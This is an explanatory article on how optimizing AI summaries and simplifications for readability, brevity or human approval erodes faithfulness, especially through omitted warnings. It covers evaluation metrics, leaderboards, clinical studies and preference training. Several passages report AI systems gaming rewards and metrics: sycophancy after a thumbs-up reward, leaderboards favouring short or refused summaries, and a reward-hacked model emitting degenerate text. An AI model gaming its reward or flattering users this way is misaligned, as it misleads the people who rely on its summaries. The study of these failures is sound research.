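# How optimizing for readable, brief or friendly text costs faithfulness in AI summaries and simplifications

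## What it means to rewrite a text faithfully

Text transformation means making a new text from an existing one, the source, by summarizing it, simplifying it or explaining it to people outside its field. Journalists, teachers and doctors have long done this by hand. Large language models, programs trained on very large collections of writing to produce text, now do it for anyone who pastes in a research paper, a hospital letter or a contract. People usually ask for a transformation because the source is too long or too hard for them, so they seldom compare the result with the source, and nothing in the result shows that a warning was left out.

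The quality at stake is faithfulness: agreement of the output with its source, so that it contains nothing unsupported, nothing distorted, and lacks nothing important. An invented example will serve throughout. Suppose the source is a note about a drug:

> In adults over 65 with stage 3 kidney disease, the drug lowered hospital admissions from 12% to 9% over 18 months. It must not be taken with ibuprofen.

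Rewrite A is "The drug keeps people with kidney disease out of hospital." Rewrite B is "In adults over 65 with stage 3 kidney disease, the drug lowered hospital admissions."

Rewrite A overgeneralizes. It extends a finding about adults over 65 at one stage of the disease to everyone with kidney disease, and it replaces a fall of three percentage points with the claim that the drug keeps people out of hospital. The source supports everything in Rewrite B. But both rewrites omit the warning about ibuprofen, a common painkiller that people buy without a prescription, so a patient who relies on B is in as much danger from ibuprofen as one who relies on A.

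### What each kind of rewriting may leave out

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines summarization as producing a shorter version of a document while preserving its information content. Only padded documents can literally be summarized this way. In practice, a summarizer may drop whatever the reader does not need.

Simplification allows less freedom. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, describe its aim as a text that more people can understand and that retains as much of the original content as possible. Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025), in *Making Knowledge Accessible*, define it more strictly, as making the words and sentences simpler while keeping the meaning the same. They distinguish it from lay summarization, which also condenses the text. Lay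 explanation may add information, such as a definition of "stage 3". A plain-language summary, written for readers without training in the field, usually combines all of these, which is part of why people disagree about its errors.

The boundaries are also easy to cross by accident. Githinji and colleagues told two mid-sized models to adapt biomedical abstracts sentence by sentence and forbade them to summarize. The models' versions still came out about 16% shorter than the abstracts, while human experts doing the same job used 9% more words than the originals. A shorter text hasn't necessarily lost anything, but explaining usually takes more words. A short text can also be hard to read. *Not too long do read* (2025) applied seven readability formulas to very short summaries of scientific papers, and the model-written summaries scored as harder than the papers' abstracts on every formula.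 Summaries by human researchers scored slightly easier.

All of this turns on what counts as important. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, give a formal version. They treat a text as a set of facts, each a triple of subject, relation and object. Write $F_{src}$ for the facts in the source, $F_{gen}$ for those in the output, and $F_{imp}$ for those that matter given the purpose of the rewrite. Then

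$$\text{loss} = (F_{src} \cap F_{imp}) \setminus F_{gen}, \qquad \text{legitimate trimming} = F_{src} \setminus F_{imp} \setminus F_{gen}.$$

The two differ only in $F_{imp}$, which depends on the audience and can't be determined from the source alone. A student practising English can do without the ibuprofen sentence, but for a patient it is the most important one in the note. For a hospital planner, the worst omission in B is probably the 12% and 9% figures.

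### Three failures, and the difference between faithful and true

An omission is a fact in the source that the reader needs and the output leaves out. An unsupported addition, which researchers often call a hallucination, is a claim in the output that the source does not contain. A distortion is a source claim that the output includes but changes in meaning, strength or scope. Overgeneralization is a distortion that makes a claim broader than the source allows. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) use nearly the same categories in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, but call them deletion, insertion and substitution.

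An error can be both an omission and an overgeneralization, which tends to happen when a simplification drops a condition. One sentence that Devaraj and colleagues examined allowed people to add short passages to a list of cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence left out those four words, and so extended the permission to the unmodified document too. Although the change in wording is an omission, its effect is an overgeneralization, and a reader would act on that effect.

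Factuality differs from faithfulness in that it requires the output to agree with the world, whatever the source contains. An output can have one without the other. Maynez and colleagues describe one system's summary of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The summary dated the election to 2016, which was correct but wasn't in the article, so the date was factual but unfaithful. The summary also renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which was neither factual nor faithful. Conversely, if a larger trial showed next year that the kidney drug does nothing, rewrite B would become false but still be faithful to its source.

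Readers can check only some of a summary's additions against the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. If a summary says the regulator rejected the vaccine, anyone with the article can see the contradiction. But if it adds news of Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, readers can't confirm or refute that from the article.

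Maynez and colleagues argued that a true addition should not count as an error if it improves the summary and background knowledge supports it. Their own data made that a risky policy at the time. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries in their study contained unsupported material, and over 90% of the material that came from outside the article was wrong. Those figures describe 2020 models and are out of date, so the case for tolerating true additions is stronger now. Lay explanations also need such additions, since even a definition of "stage 3" is one. Vendeville and colleagues draw a line that seems workable. They treat a new fact as a clarification if the reader needs it and as an error otherwise, even if it is true.

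A larger disagreement is over whether a faithful text can leave information out. For Maynez and colleagues, a summary fails when some span of it lacks support in the document. Rewrite B has no such span, so it passes. It also passes under the definition in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which equates faithfulness with not misrepresenting or changing the information in the request. B fails only under a definition that counts omissions. A developer who only checks each claim in the output against the source will therefore approve B.

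Omission also seems to be common. Vendeville and colleagues collected 2,659 annotations of scientific sentences that language-model systems had simplified in 2024. Annotators marked a loss of important content in 19.6% of cases, unnecessary additions in 15.7%, a contradiction of the source in 13.5%, an overgeneralization in 11.5%, and a factual error that did not contradict the source in 0.9%. The annotators often disagreed on these labels, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. A reader who checked only for false statements would miss the most common error, because a sentence can leave out a fact without saying anything false.

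### The Flesch-Kincaid grade

Readability is much easier to put a number on. A readability score is a formula that estimates reading difficulty from the length of words and sentences, and the most familiar one comes from the US Navy. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, tested 531 enlisted personnel on passages from training manuals with every fifth word blanked out. A passage received the school grade at which half the readers could fill in at least 35% of the blanks. The researchers then looked for the combination of sentence length and word length that best predicted those grades:

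$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The kidney note has 28 words in 2 sentences and 49 syllables, counting figures as a reader would pronounce them. Its score is 0.39 × 14 + 11.8 × 1.75 − 15.59 = 10.5, which corresponds to the tenth or eleventh grade of an American school. Rewrite A has 10 words and 15 syllables in one sentence, so its score is 3.9 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 6.0, a large improvement by this measure.

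Calculating the grade in the same way for a few more versions shows how little it depends on meaning. "A reversed" is the sentence "The drug keeps people with kidney disease stuck in hospital." Rewrite C is fuller: "In adults over 65 with stage 3 kidney disease, the drug cut hospital admissions. Over 18 months, the rate fell from 12% to 9%. Do not take the drug with ibuprofen."

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade | Warning kept? |
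|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 28 | 2 | 49 | 10.5 | yes |
| A | 10 | 1 | 15 | 6.0 | no |
| A reversed | 10 | 1 | 15 | 6.0 | no |
| B | 14 | 1 | 25 | 10.9 | no |
| Source minus its last sentence | 21 | 1 | 38 | 14.0 | no |
| C | 31 | 3 | 50 | 7.5 | yes |

A and its opposite get the same grade. B is half as long as the source but scores slightly harder, by well under the one-grade error that Kincaid and colleagues allowed for. Deleting only the warning makes the text score much harder, because the warning is a short sentence that lowers the average sentence length. The formula has no built-in bias against warnings, but it doesn't detect them either, so removing one can raise or lower the grade. C keeps every fact and still scores three grades easier than the source, with only three extra words.

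Kincaid and colleagues noticed in 1975 that a writer could improve a readability score simply by cutting sentences in two. Tanprasert and Kauchak inserted a full stop at a random point in every sentence of one simplification system's output, and the average grade level fell from 5.0 to 1.4. When they also replaced the longest word in each sentence with "the", it fell to 0.2.

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) found in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the formula is still the most common readability measure in research on plain-language summaries. When they compared it with people's ratings of 60 summaries, the correlation was only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Language models acting as judges reached up to 0.56, and *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) reports a similar advantage for them across five datasets. But a better measure of readability does not measure faithfulness.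 Cachola and colleagues gave the judging models the summary without its source, so a warning missing from the summary could not have affected the rating.

### How a score becomes behaviour

A flawed score does more harm when developers train a model to raise it than when it only appears in a table. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it broadly takes a model already trained on general text, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's outputs receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. In preference training, the reward comes from people's choices. Raters pick the better of two outputs, and developers typically train a second model to predict those picks and use its predictions as the reward.

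If the reward were only a low Flesch-Kincaid grade, A, at 6.0, would beat C, at 7.5, and training would make texts like A more common, even if nobody wanted the warning removed. Human ratings are a far better signal than this formula, but they also miss some unfaithful changes, especially when checking takes effort. Hosking and colleagues found that factuality and faithfulness errors had only a small influence on raters' overall scores, and that raters overlooked more of these errors in confidently worded text.

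In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which people care about $L$ attributes, but an optimizer's objective includes only $J < L$ of them. All the attributes draw on a limited resource. They prove that if the optimizer settles at a final state, every attribute outside the objective is at its lowest possible value there. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to improve an attribute in the objective. That would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

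In a summary with a word limit, the words are the resource. The ibuprofen warning takes up seven of them, and if no part of the reward depends on the warning, using those seven words for something else always increases the reward. The theorem describes optimization carried to its end, which real training is not. It also assumes that the attributes compete, but readability and faithfulness compete only partly, as C shows. The theorem still gives a reason to expect steady pressure on whatever goes unscored, but it doesn't estimate how large the loss will be.

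Training can also reward a quality and still weaken it if another reward is stronger. For a 2025 ChatGPT update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company as saying that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (pleasing users at the expense of accuracy) in check.

### Three candidate explanations

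When a model's summary loses a warning, the objective is not necessarily to blame. "Objective" here means only what developers and users push the model towards: the training reward, the instruction in the prompt, and the metric used to choose which version to release.

 

Maynez and colleagues point out that training without reinforcement learning does not necessarily reward faithfulness either. Developers trained the summarizers of the time to reproduce human reference summaries word by word, and those references often contained facts that the articles lacked. If the objective is the cause, a new reward or instruction should change how much the same model leaves out.

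The task itself may be the cause instead, because anyone who simplifies a text discards something. The best evidence for this comes from human editors. Devaraj and colleagues had annotators compare news sentences with the versions that professional editors had written for the least skilled of four groups of readers. In 42.9% of the pairs a deletion had removed the main idea, and only 15.8% showed no deletion or a trivial one. The true rate of loss is presumably lower than 42.9%, because the annotators compared the texts sentence by sentence, so a fact that an editor had moved to the next sentence would count as lost. The results still fit the explanation. Where the main idea was gone, the new sentence was on average half as long as the old one, and in Simple English Wikipedia, where the rewriting is much lighter, only 3.5% of the pairs had lost their main idea. If the task is the cause, skilled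 people should lose about as much as models do at the same length, and the loss should grow as the text gets shorter.

A model may also lack the ability to rewrite faithfully, because it misreads the source or fails to work out which sentence is essential to a patient. One medical sentence in the same study reported no difference in operating time or complication rates between treatments. A model rewrote this as "not enough evidence to determine if there was an important difference". The new sentence is about twice as long as the original and no easier to read, so neither brevity nor readability can explain the change. If ability is the cause, stronger models should lose less of the meaning under the same instruction. The two models that Githinji and colleagues tested wrote at almost the same Flesch-Kincaid grade, 11.8 and 11.5, yet one kept 65% of the source's vocabulary and the other 43%.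 Shared vocabulary is a rough measure of shared meaning, but the gap suggests that reading level alone does not determine how far a text must drift from its source.

The explanations can all be true of the same text. A tight word limit forces the model to omit something, the reward influences what it omits first, and a weak model chooses badly. But they need different remedies, since changing the reward will not help if fifty words are too few for the facts, nor will a longer limit if the model misinterprets them. Rewrite A alone is consistent with any of the explanations. Distinguishing them requires comparisons that change one factor at a time, such as the same model under two instructions, a person and a model at the same length, or an old and a new model with the same prompt.

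## How faithfulness and omission are measured

Comparisons of that kind need one number for what a rewrite gets wrong and another for what it leaves out. The support rate is the share of the output's claims that the source supports. Coverage is the share of the source's important facts that the output keeps. If the output makes $n$ claims, and each important fact $f$ in the source has a weight $w_f$, then

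$$\text{support rate} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{n}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{f\ \text{kept}} w_f}{\sum_{\text{all}\ f} w_f}.$$

Rewrite B of the kidney note ("In adults over 65 with stage 3 kidney disease, the drug lowered hospital admissions") makes one claim, and the source supports it, so its support rate is 1/1. The note contains five facts: the fall in admissions, its size, the period it covers, the patient group, and the warning not to take the drug with ibuprofen. B includes only the fall and the patient group, so its coverage is 2/5 if the facts have equal weight, and 2/9 if the warning has a weight of 5 and the others 1 each.

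Both fractions depend on judgment calls. A sentence with ten details, one of them wrong, scores 0/1 if it counts as one claim and 9/10 if each detail counts separately. The weights are harder to settle, because the note gives no basis for weighting the warning at 5 rather than 3 or 50.

### How the automatic measures work

The oldest measures still in wide use count shared words. ROUGE, which dates from 2004, compares the output with a reference, usually a human-written summary of the same source. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1 recall, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the output. A word that occurs twice in the reference counts twice only if the output also contains it at least twice. Suppose the reference is rewrite C, whose three sentences give the result, the figures and the warning ("Do not take the drug with ibuprofen"). The table treats each sentence as one claim.

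| Version | Support rate | Coverage | Coverage, warning weighted 5 | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3/3 | 5/5 | 9/9 | 100% |
| C without the word "not" | 2/3 | 4/5 | 4/9 | 97% |
| C without the warning | 2/2 | 4/5 | 4/9 | 77% |
| C without the sentence of figures | 2/2 | 3/5 | 7/9 | 68% |
| B | 1/1 | 2/5 | 2/9 | 42% |

Deleting "not" turns the warning into advice to take the two drugs together, but it removes only one word in 31. Deleting the whole warning lowers the ROUGE score less than deleting the figures does, because the warning is shorter. ROUGE does fall when a summary omits content, as B's low score shows, but the drop depends on how many words are missing, and a complete summary that used different words would also score lower.

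A measure that scores text against a reference also depends on the quality of that reference. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was strict, since a concise note may properly leave out some of what was said. Still, a program that reproduced such a note exactly would get full marks even though its output had the same gaps.

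Newer measures compare numerical representations of the words instead of the words themselves, so a synonym can earn credit, but they haven't clearly solved the problem. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) reports that when researchers appended unrelated sentences to summaries, word-overlap scores fell, as they should. The measures most often recommended as more sensitive to content were the least reliable at detecting the additions. Almost every measure's score also changed when the researchers changed only the length of the prose.

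Entailment models can score a rewrite against its source instead of a reference. An entailment model is a classifier that receives two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second. Developers enter the source as the first text and each output sentence as the second, then combine the results. "Do take the drug with ibuprofen" contradicts the source, so a good entailment model catches this error, which barely lowers a ROUGE score. But the model can't detect a missing sentence, because if the source implies two sentences together, it also implies each of them alone. (Deleting a condition inside a sentence is different, since that can overgeneralize the claim.) Developers can reverse the test and check whether the output implies each source sentence. That would flag the lost warning, but it would also flag every detail that the writer was right to cut.

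Rewording also causes problems for faithfulness measures. This matters for simplification because a measure whose score drops after a faithful paraphrase will penalize accurate simplifications. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tests measures on seven kinds of change to summaries, including paraphrases and versions with less varied vocabulary, which were produced under instructions not to change the meaning. A sound measure should score those versions like the originals. Two trained scorers, MiniCheck and UniEval, were the most stable overall.

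Question-answering measures use software to pick out phrases in one text, write a question that each phrase answers, try to answer the questions from the other text, and compare the answers. Questions written from the output test whether the source supports it, while questions written from the source test whether the output covers it. For example, "What must patients not take with this drug?" can be answered from the kidney note but not from B. These measures can detect omissions, but only of facts the questions cover, and a failure at any stage looks like a fault in the summary. *PlainQAFact* (2025) presents a measure of this type for biomedical plain-language summaries. It also retrieves outside material to check the definitions that lay explanations add. On summaries deliberately falsified using a language model, picking out the phrases with the language model Llama 3.1 raised the AUC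 from 89.6 to 93.8. The AUC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen sound summary scores higher than a randomly chosen falsified one.

Claim-splitting measures compute the support rate almost directly. A language model splits the output into its smallest checkable statements, a second step checks each one against the source, and the score is the average result. Unlike a single score for the whole text, this shows which statements are wrong. But the splitting can introduce errors. For example, "The drug lowered hospital admissions" is a reasonable fragment of B, but it omits the patient group. Splitting the source instead and looking for each fact in the output measures coverage, but someone must first decide which facts matter.

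The newest family of measures, model judges, has no fixed scoring procedure. A developer gives a language model the source, the output and an instruction, and the model returns a verdict or a score. Judges handle paraphrase well and don't need a reference text, but whether they notice missing facts has to be tested.

### Damaging texts on purpose

Researchers usually test what a measure misses by damaging a text and checking whether the score falls. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) systematized this with 34 templates for six writing tasks, where each template targets one quality. For instance, dropping all the function words should lower any score meant to measure fluency. In 2024, Guo and colleagues applied the approach to plain-language summaries with APPLS, a collection of damaged texts for testing measures. One of its methods swaps entities, so that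 a summary names the wrong thing. *PlainQAFact* reuses that method and reports the best result of all the automatic measures it compared on one biomedical dataset. However, a swapped entity is fairly easy to detect because the wrong word appears in the text, where software can check it.

Fox and colleagues, who work on AI scribes (programs that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note), built the harder test. They use a model judge in their own commercial evaluation, so they had some reason to hope that judges work. They took notes they had checked and corrected, and made a copy of each with a single error. The error was a fully or partly omitted fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. A judge scored the two notes in each pair separately, and they measured how often the damaged note scored lower, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

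Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The best version had explicit instructions to check completeness, graded from 0 to 10, and combined eight attempts. It reached only 0.68 even when the missing fact was clinically critical.

Telling a judge to look for gaps mostly made it more likely to flag any note, whether or not something was missing. When asked to check completeness and give a yes-or-no verdict, the judges flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the notes with nothing wrong. Fox and colleagues think this is because "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. A judge can look up an invented symptom in the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves no text in the note to look up.

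These results are limited to judges from one model family that had to answer without extended reasoning. A judge from another family, whose reasoning could not be switched off, flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged under 4% of the sound ones. It was still far better at finding added content than omissions. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as plain errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

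Checking the note one fact at a time improved the detection of omissions. A model first listed the facts in the transcript and then answered, for each one, whether the note contained it. Run as separate steps, this procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound notes. A single long prompt that described the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions still miss most omissions. They also fail when the note mentions a fact twice and loses one of the mentions, although that is arguably the least serious case.

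### What hallucination leaderboards reward

Public rankings of models mostly report the share of summaries that fail a check for hallucinations. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, has run one of the best-known rankings since 2023 and relaunched it in November 2025 with more than 7,700 articles. Each model is instructed to summarize each article concisely, without outside knowledge, in no more than 20% of the article's length. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

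A summary limited to 20% of the kidney note's length can have five words. "The drug lowered hospital admissions" and "Do not take with ibuprofen" both fit. A detector should pass both, so they would tie on this leaderboard. If the ibuprofen warning has a weight of 5, the first summary covers 1/9 of the weighted content and the second covers 5/9.

Short summaries also do well for a simple statistical reason. Suppose each claim that a model writes has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A summary of $n$ claims then contains at least one error with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 5% for five claims and 18% for twenty. By writing five claims instead of twenty, the same model can cut its apparent hallucination rate by almost three quarters, and by more if it also sticks to the claims that are hardest to get wrong. Vectara's 20% limit is a maximum with no corresponding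 minimum, and refusals don't count against a model's hallucination rate. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length and the share of articles it summarized, so a careful reader can spot very short summaries or frequent refusals, but neither figure shows whether a summary kept the right facts.

When the new version opened, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. The stronger models may infer more, or the small model may stay closer to the article's wording, but the hallucination rate alone can't show which. On FACTS Grounding, a ranking on the data-science site Kaggle where higher scores are better, the newsletter writer Doroshenko reported GPT-5.2 in first place in March 2026, with 76.17%. Newer models have since replaced these, so neither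 list is a guide to the systems people use at the end of 2026.

The detectors also make errors. Vectara's researchers acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that both specially trained detectors and model judges still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. When only a point or two separates the leading models, some of that gap may come from the detector.

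### Finding the facts that a summary lacks

A leaderboard for coverage would need a list of important facts for every source, and such lists are slow and expensive for people to make. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University instead used archived summaries of hospital stays, which clinicians have been writing for decades. Each summary shows which parts of a patient's file a clinician thought worth passing on, and the researchers used these choices to train a model that predicts importance.

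One study used clinical notes from 5,000 admissions to one medical center, 2.9 million sentences in all, and the "brief hospital course" for each admission, the section of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. A language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled every sentence in the notes by whether the clinician's summary stated it directly (5.9%), reflected it indirectly (30.5%) or did not use it (63.5%). A much smaller network then learned to predict from a sentence and its surroundings whether a clinician would have used it.

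To check a new machine-written summary, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the patient's file by predicted importance and keeps the top 100. A language model examines whether the summary covers each of the 100, and the system lists those it doesn't cover as candidate omissions:

$$\text{candidates} = \{\text{100 highest-ranked sentences}\} \cap \{\text{sentences the summary does not cover}\}.$$

This also turns the task into lookups, which helped Fox and colleagues' judges, but it uses a learned ranking instead of a list that a model generates anew each time. One summary takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents, because the expensive language model processes only 100 sentences, however long the file is.

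Lin and colleagues first validated the ranking. On 750 admissions that the network had not seen, it reached an AUC of 0.828 (0.5 is chance), against 0.806 for GPT-5-mini asked to judge importance directly and 0.593 for preferring long sentences. The narrow lead over GPT-5-mini is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5-mini also produced the labels used as the answer key, and those labels agreed only moderately with clinicians. On 300 sentences that clinicians labelled themselves, GPT-5-mini's direct judgments scored slightly higher than the ranking, 0.857 against 0.820, a difference that could be chance.

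The second test is more persuasive. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed each system's top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 machine-written summaries, without knowing which system had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of OmitEHR's 250 candidates as clinically meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. For a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini judged importance, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed in 24 of the 25 summaries, and the other pipeline did so in 12. The two did about equally well on the single top candidate, so OmitEHR's advantage came from the candidates ranked below it.

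Nobody knows how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because clinicians would have had to read whole files of about 580 sentences each to find out. The reviewers also saw a short machine-written explanation beside each candidate, and the lists contained no unimportant decoys to test how readily they would confirm one. The system learned what clinicians tell other clinicians, so it may miss facts that a patient going home needs but that doctors seldom write down for each other because every doctor knows them. The ibuprofen warning could easily be one of these.

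### Grading errors by harm

Two summaries with the same coverage can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure to address this problem in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They all worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes notes from medical consultations. They ran 18 experiments on 25 consultations each, mostly varying the prompt or the sequence of steps given to GPT-4, now an old model. They recruited 50 doctors to check the notes.

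Two doctors compared each note with its transcript. They checked the note's sentences for hallucinations and looked for clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had omitted. They marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

The team then graded the risk from major errors with a scheme adapted from medical-device safety. One scale rates likelihood from very low to very high, with cut-offs at 1%, 10%, 60% and 90%. The other rates the consequence, from "minor" (such as a slight injury with quick recovery) up to "major" (the death of one patient) and "catastrophic" (the deaths of several). The risk grade combines the two, so a rare omission that could kill a patient isn't averaged together with a common one that only causes inconvenience.

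The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and omissions of 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. These percentages look comparable but have different denominators. A transcript averaged about 110 sentences and a note about 29, so the counts are much further apart:

| | Errors | Per note | Major errors | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 0.4 | 84 (44%) | 0.2 |
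| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.8 | 286 (17%) | 0.6 |

As Asgari and colleagues stress, an individual hallucination was more likely to be major than an individual omission. But there were nine times as many omissions, so major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The 3.45% omission rate also doesn't imply 96.55% coverage of the important facts, because its denominator includes every sentence spoken, even greetings. The share of important facts omitted must have been higher.

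Omissions also outnumbered hallucinations in a smaller study of software in hospital use. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from 10 physicians on 147 machine-written summaries of patients' files. Lin and colleagues report that the comments mentioned 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. The rare additions and distortions could still be serious. One summary described a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve as "severe".

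Asgari and colleagues' rates combine good and bad set-ups, so they don't describe any particular product. The differences between set-ups are more informative, because they show that much of what was omitted depended on the instructions, with the model and the consultations unchanged. One prompt produced 24 major omissions in 25 notes. A revised prompt that asked for allergies, exact quantities and all important negative findings produced 10, although both prompts demanded "ultra-concise" notes. In a series of notes with a fixed structure, similar changes reduced the number from 61 to none.

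When GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, major omissions rose to 47 and major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25. Listing facts helps a judge find gaps, but here it made the notes worse, perhaps because the model couldn't recover facts that the list had missed or garbled. When clinicians wrote the notes themselves, they omitted less than the model but added slightly more that the transcript didn't support. This is evidence against shortening alone as the cause of the omissions.

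### How far experts agree on what matters

All these figures rest on somebody's view of what is important, so it matters whether a second expert would share it. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two people who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time by accident. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each person says yes. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

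The two clinicians who reviewed candidates for Lin and colleagues agreed on 73.6% of those from the GPT-5-mini pipeline. But one confirmed 23.6% of the candidates and the other 16.4%, so they would have agreed on 67.7% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.736 − 0.677) / (1 − 0.677), or 0.18. For OmitEHR's candidates, raw agreement was slightly lower, at 72.0%, but kappa was 0.43 because the clinicians confirmed many more of them, which lowered the agreement expected by chance.

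Experts find it easier to agree on whether a summary contains a fact than on whether the fact is important. When two clinicians sorted 300 sentences by whether the summary stated them, reflected them indirectly or did not use them, their agreement was 0.65 on a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less. Lack of importance was also the main reason reviewers rejected OmitEHR's candidates. Of the candidates that at least one reviewer rejected, 82% were called clinically unimportant and only 37% were said to be already covered by the summary, with some drawing both objections.

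Written criteria seem to make grading more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the severity of missing details without guidance, the models' agreement (kappa) was 0.18. With a written rubric it was 0.66, though the second comparison used a different pair of models and more items, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to 32 findings between them. They matched the existing grades in 25 cases and were never more than one grade away, but one tended to be stricter than the existing grades and the other more lenient.

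Disagreement over whether to list a fact can change the score more than disagreement over its weight. If one doctor gives the ibuprofen warning a weight of 5 and another gives it a 3, rewrite B's coverage is 22% or 29%, and both doctors would call it a poor summary for a patient. If a third doctor leaves the warning off the list because it seems too obvious, B keeps two of the four remaining facts, and its coverage rises to 50%.

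## Summarization models trained on human preferences

Before 2020, developers mostly trained summarizers to reproduce human reference summaries, or rewarded them for a high ROUGE score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) rewarded models at OpenAI for writing summaries that people preferred. Training summarizers on human preferences largely grew from this experiment. It also tests fairly directly whether such training reduces faithfulness, because the researchers compared the same models before and after the training.

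### How the training worked

The researchers used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers first trained GPT-3-style language models to imitate these summaries, which gave them their starting models.

Hired labelers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post. Before reading the post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post could easily miss. Their instructions listed six qualities roughly in order of weight. Accuracy came third, after capturing the essence of the post and clarity, and before serving the same purpose as the post, conciseness and style.

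The team collected 64,832 comparisons and trained a reward model to predict the choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for summary $y$ of post $x$, and labelers preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When this loss is minimized, the difference between two texts' rewards equals the log odds of labelers choosing one over the other. Suppose labelers choose rewrite C of the kidney note, which includes the ibuprofen warning, over rewrite A in 80% of comparisons. C's reward should then be higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. But if labelers don't notice whether the warning is there, they will split evenly between versions that differ only in the warning, and including it won't raise the reward.

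In the last step, reinforcement learning trained the summarizer to raise

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of the summary under the model in training and $\pi_0$ its probability under the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With the researchers' value of β, 0.05, a summary that has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23. The penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of text that the reward model learned to score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a forerunner of the experiment, includes samples from a model trained without the penalty to write cheerful continuations of stories. It produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" and still earned high rewards.

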